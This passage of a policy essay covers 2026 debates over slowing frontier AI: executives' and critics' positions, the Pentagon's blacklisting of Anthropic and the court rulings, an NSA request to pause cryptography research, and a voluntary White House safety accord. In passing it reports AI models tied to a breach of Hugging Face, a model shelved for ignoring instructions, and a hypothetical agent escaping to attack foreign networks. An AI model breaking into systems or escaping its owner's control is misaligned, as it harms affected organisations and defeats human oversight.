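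The filing is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the institute suggests, since a company selling shares has to tell investors about important risks. The critics were also writing before Amodei announced the training delay. But they were right that Anthropic was publicly calling for a slowdown while going faster than before, as METR had just found.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period and the proposals for outside checks but thinks the plan falls far short. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to push hard for an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

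Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while the AI Futures Project thinks many years are necessary. If Amodei is right, a slowdown among American companies could provide a useful share of that time. But if many years are needed, no slowdown that fits within the American lead will be enough, and an agreement with China becomes essential. Nobody has yet made a superintelligence safe, so the longer estimate seems the more prudent basis for a plan.

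They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. Lifland expects endless disputes over whether safeguards are adequate, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could check a cap without deciding whether a model was safe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of leading the field to set a good example, because Anthropic's progress pushes competitors to go faster and its example only encourages them to adopt a safety standard that Mowshowitz considers woefully inadequate. Amodei admits that a company can still influence others from second place, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence.

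Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, defends the refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but a 60 percent chance if someone else does, then stopping would make things worse unless the others stopped too. The logic is sound, but every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none of them stops.

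### Suspicions of hype and self-interest

Other critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days earlier, and warning that its AI might soon build its own successors is also a way to advertise how powerful that AI is. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow might also protect the leading companies from new competitors.

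Such motives probably played some part but do not explain everything. OpenAI gave something up by delaying both a very large stock-market listing and a flagship model. The argument about hype is also weak evidence about whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a narrower suspicion about Anthropic's training delay, asking whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell from an announcement, but METR's embedded staff may be able to, because they can see the company's plans and talk to the people who made them. If they publicly confirm that Anthropic changed its schedule, the suspicion will be much harder to defend.

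### The case against slowing down

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown on September 15. He argued that companies already have a strong reason to make AI safe, because people will not want agents that don't do what they ask. Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also fits this argument, since a model that ignores instructions is a poor product.

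But customers can punish only failures that they notice and that affect them. Hugging Face was not harmed by a product it had chosen to buy. One of the models involved in the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer could have rejected it. Market pressure gives companies little reason to be careful with AI that they use only for their own research, where the July signatories expected the danger to grow fastest.

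Huang said that a company should pause if its product is unsafe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. His advice may be right for many ordinary defects, which engineers can fix as they go, but it depends on the company recognizing a danger in time. OpenAI did not link its own models to the Hugging Face breach until days after Hugging Face had detected and contained it. Huang also has an obvious financial interest, since more than 90 percent of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue came from data centers.

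The financial analyst Dan Ives raised a more practical objection: Meta and other developers would use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. Chinese companies could do the same, and Z.AI raised another $5 billion the same weekend that the American executives expressed agreement with each other. The danger is just as real despite this competition, but the leading companies have a reason to keep their delays short until others join.

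### What the July statement changed

Much of what followed the employees' statement was already under way when it appeared. Nearly eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had asked for a way to slow down. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week before the statement, and Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A few days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI published a post supporting international rules on when AI development should slow or stop.

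Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees, but he gave faster progress and the breach as his two reasons for changing his mind. Martin attributes the wider change in opinion to the breach, evidence that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons, and the cumulative effect of many warnings. The employees' statement was one of those warnings. Coxon's resignation came much closer to the September essay and drew attention from Congress, so it may have had more immediate influence than the statement, which a thousand people signed.

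The company heads would therefore probably have called for some kind of slowdown in 2026 even if their employees had said nothing. OpenAI would also have had good reason to shelve a model that failed its safety tests. The statement may still have helped the heads agree so quickly, because each already knew that senior people at competing companies had publicly accepted the idea. It also gave politicians evidence that the worry was not limited to one company, although nobody can say how much difference that made.

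Meta is the closest thing to a test of whether employees could move a reluctant company. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed the July statement, but seven weeks later Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. The signatories had asked the government for help and demanded nothing of him, so he did not have to choose between his plans and his researchers. No company's employees had said what they would do if their employer refused to slow down.

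## Governments as a force for and against restraint in AI

Most of the 2026 proposals for slowing AI need a government to carry them out. Companies want legal protection if they coordinate, and only a state can restrain a company that refuses to join. But that year the Trump administration punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with its models, and in September President Trump rejected a slowdown. By December his administration had reportedly asked AI companies to pause a line of research that alarmed it. Officials seem to favor restraint when it protects the state's security, but oppose it if the state might lose an advantage.

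### The argument that a rival will build it anyway

Officials who oppose slowing down usually argue that a rival state will build whatever their own country gives up. They assume that the rival can build it soon enough to matter, that it will do so regardless of what anyone else does, and that losing the race would be worse than running it. The hydrogen bomb is a good precedent for their argument, since Stalin would probably have built one even if Truman had not.

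American policy largely takes the AI race for granted. The full title of the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* begins with "Winning the Race". In its AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in *When the court said Orwellian*, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of software that sorts satellite images, but it is much harder to defend for AI that its makers might lose control of, because the first country to build such AI would also be the first in danger.

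Estimates of the American lead over China are rough. Amodei thinks it is rarely more than six to twelve months. Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* quotes an analysis that puts China "probably about a year behind" and credits American controls on chip exports. Outsiders can compare only the models they have access to, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they have not released.

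The US government's own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publishes comparisons with Chinese models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises that work but also cites a June Wall Street Journal report that the White House had restricted the unit. Officials who want to base policy on a race with China should want good measurements of who is ahead.

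The US lead over China also depends partly on what American companies do. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency warned of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If Chinese companies rely on it, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, since they would have fewer new models to copy.

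The United States may be able to pause AI development for longer than its lead over China without falling behind, if Chinese companies make some of their progress by copying new American models. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese companies are nine months behind when American companies stop completely. At their usual pace, they would catch up in nine months. If a third of their progress came from copying new American models, they would need thirteen and a half months, and if half did, eighteen. They could keep learning from older models for a while, which would shorten these times, but the United States could lengthen them by protecting its models from theft.

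### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese policy gives some support to the claim that China will press ahead regardless. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. It created a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) fund for the chip industry in 2024 and a fund of about 60 billion yuan for AI in early 2025. The Chinese military buys AI from private companies and universities.

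The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aimed to get factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI, and it set targets for how widely people would use it. Chinese companies must submit many public AI services for a security assessment before launch, although officials largely check for forbidden political content. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

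These policies show that China's government wants a strong AI industry and is willing to restrict it. They don't show whether China would race to build superintelligence or stop if the United States held back. Public documents are also weak evidence about secret work, as Biopreparat demonstrated. American officials who are certain that China will never accept limits, and campaigners who are certain that it would, are therefore claiming more than they know.

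The argument can also be self-fulfilling, because Chinese officials can cite American plans to win the race to argue that China has no choice but to compete.

### State money and private companies

The US government buys leading AI models from the companies that build them rather than building its own. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data to train AI for research.

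A later national security memorandum directed the military and intelligence agencies to update their purchasing rules within 120 days and quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers, according to Fudan University. Using several suppliers is sensible because any one of them might fail, but it also makes a company that refuses a particular use easier to replace.

Because private companies develop AI, researchers can resign, join a competitor or talk to the press, freedoms that Soviet weapons scientists lacked. A government could take much of that freedom away by moving the most advanced work into a secret program, but it would need the companies' staff, chips and data centers. The Pentagon could not simply buy Anthropic's agreement in 2026, since $200 million is very little to a company that can raise $81 billion from investors, so it tried threats instead.

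### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

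Anthropic asked for fairly little. The limits existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

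Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

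The Pentagon had a serious argument about who should decide how a country fights, since most people would not want a software supplier to overrule an elected government in the middle of a war. But Anthropic had stated its terms in advance, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Instead, it tried to cut Anthropic off from customers who had nothing to do with the dispute, which would make other companies think carefully before setting their own limits.

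### What competitors, their staff and the courts did

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The company said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. Google agreed to similar wording in April. Anthropic was penalized for its refusal, and the Pentagon soon had other suppliers.

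By contrast, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic on March 13, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This is some of the best evidence that researchers can agree on a limit while their employers compete for the business, although signing a brief is much easier than refusing to work on a military contract. Four technology trade associations also filed a brief for Anthropic, perhaps because their members thought they could receive the same treatment.

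The case went to two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but struck down Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

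On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott.

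In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

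Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it kept its two limits and still went public in November. The government did not entirely stop using its models. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA had obtained exemptions and was already using versions of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. A company with many other customers and a product the government badly wants can survive this kind of pressure, but a start-up that depended on military contracts probably could not.

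### George Davida and the 1981 review of cryptography papers

The NSA has also asked researchers to hold back. In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he was trying to patent, then withdrew the order after protests. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a way to see cryptography papers before publication. At his request, the American Council on Education set up a group to study the problem. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university officials and the NSA's general counsel.

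In February 1981 the group proposed a voluntary trial. The NSA could ask authors to send it their papers, and could then request changes or a delay. If an author disagreed, a committee of five would review the case and advise. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would appoint three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The author could still publish against the committee's advice.

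Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that businesses and private citizens increasingly needed good cryptography, and that restrictions would discourage Americans from working on it while foreigners carried on. He also worried that the controls would spread to neighboring fields. He thought the NSA should protect its position by staying ahead of other researchers instead of holding them back.

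Few researchers used the system. They had little reason to, since nobody penalized authors who ignored it, and those who used it could lose priority while they waited. The NSA also could not rely on every reader of a paper to keep it secret. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it online.

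The arrangement helped calm the quarrel between the NSA and the universities, but it probably lasted because it required so little. Davida was right that it could not stop the spread of cryptography.

### The request to pause code-breaking research in 2026

In 2026 AI companies discovered that their unreleased models were unexpectedly good at the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about their progress. The companies had not broken the encryption in general use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

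The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei adds that some officials feared China would steal the results, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA has since disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

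On December 5 the two companies published a joint statement in which they did not confirm the request or announce a pause. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, reported them promptly and restricted access to the findings. They said they would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also promised to move their own systems by mid-2027 to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses they found.

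The companies defended continued testing by citing Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but not slower discovery. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause might only leave defenders less prepared. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Davida, who had no such company, made much the same argument 45 years earlier.

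The NSA's position was stronger in 2026 than in 1981. In 1981 anyone with a pencil and enough training could work on cryptography, while the recent discoveries came from unreleased models at a few companies that the government already dealt with. The companies also had little to gain from breaking encryption that they and their customers relied on. They could keep their methods secret with almost no harm to their business, whereas a professor who agreed to delay a paper gave up the main reward for writing it.

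The NSA also seems to have wanted different things in the two episodes. Around 1980 it hoped to slow the spread of strong codes, while in December 2026 it was publicly urging an immediate move to stronger ones. But it also breaks codes, and a small team reporting to it could give it knowledge nobody else had. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the research had stopped or had only become secret.

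### Government review of unreleased models

The cryptography request was part of a broader change. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release, 17 months after he revoked his predecessor's safety order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Fear of what Mythos could do to computer systems prompted the order. CGTN (2026) reports that an early draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, the companies wanted 14, and the two sides settled on 30.

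Officials appear to have gone further in private. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". In June the government also restricted access to some of Anthropic's models. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* cites unofficial sources who say the government had first asked the company to disable Mythos temporarily, and Anthropic had refused. If that is accurate, the government was more cautious than Anthropic in this case.

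These interventions show that a government can slow a frontier AI company. But officials kept much about them secret, so Congress and the public could not judge whether the officials had acted on good evidence or favored some companies.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

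1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure the model does not break into other systems.
2. **An internal audit team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organization assesses the same controls.
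4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors.

Trump's AI safety accord creates no legal duties, though he called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it and reported that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. An evaluator whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while the banks that sold them paid for the ratings.

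None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. The accord also has no stopping point like the one in the Seoul commitments of 2024. Huang and Zuckerberg, who had both rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, could sign the accord without changing their minds.

The signatories disagreed about the accord's purpose. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a success in itself. The companies accepted that laws might eventually make sense. A future law could build on existing auditors and committees, as NIH built its guidelines on the biologists' statement from Asilomar. But Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so in the short run the accord works more as a substitute for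 binding rules than as a step toward them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which might help them coordinate. But Trump's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law. Oil companies that had fixed prices once argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1940 because Congress had not authorized the price fixing. So a private agreement to slow down would still need a law authorizing it.

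### A joint appeal and a hotline

Heads of state also jointly called for restraint that September. Such an appeal can make a treaty easier to propose, but it cannot bind companies in countries whose governments have not accepted any limits.

TechSpot reported on a more practical proposal, a hotline that the United States and China would use to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. It is modeled on the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, for example, a prompt warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack.

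A hotline for reporting AI accidents is one of the easiest agreements for two governments to reach, because neither would have to give up any capability. It would not slow AI in either country, but it would give officials some practice in sharing bad news before they attempted anything harder. Each government would have to admit to accidents quickly, though, and the Soviet Union denied the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for more than a decade.

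### Whether restraint can do without governments

The strongest argument for relying on governments is that they can restrain people who never agreed to a voluntary norm. Scientists' disapproval did not stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies, and an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind Meta. A government can also require inspections, allow competitors to coordinate and negotiate with other governments.

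Governments also have some control over the chips used to develop AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes that states monitor large clusters of AI chips, because software is much harder to track. Most of these chips depend on three companies: Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies TSMC's machines. Governments have already used export controls to restrict who can buy the chips, although more to win the AI race than to slow it.

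The case against relying on governments is that they have often caused restraint to fail. They funded the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet biological weapons, and in 2026 the US government punished a company for keeping two fairly modest limits. A stronger government role in AI could undermine restraint again, because an agency that can block a dangerous model can also demand a model without safeguards, and officials can classify the evidence researchers would need to object.

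Governments can support restraint or undermine it, and which they do depends largely on what officials believe they would lose by it. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had little use for them. The companies and the NSA cooperated on encryption because nearly everyone in Washington wanted American codes to be secure. Most officials still see more capable AI as an advantage to the country that gets it first. They might change their minds if they came to believe that such a system would escape its owner's control, because they would then value their own country's restraint as much as a rival's.

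Even then, other governments can respond to the restraint only if they see it. If the NSA quietly holds back an American model, the Chinese government has no reason to hold back one of its own. In 1942 Soviet physicists took American silence about fission as a sign of a secret bomb project, and Chinese officials might draw a similar conclusion from American silence about AI.
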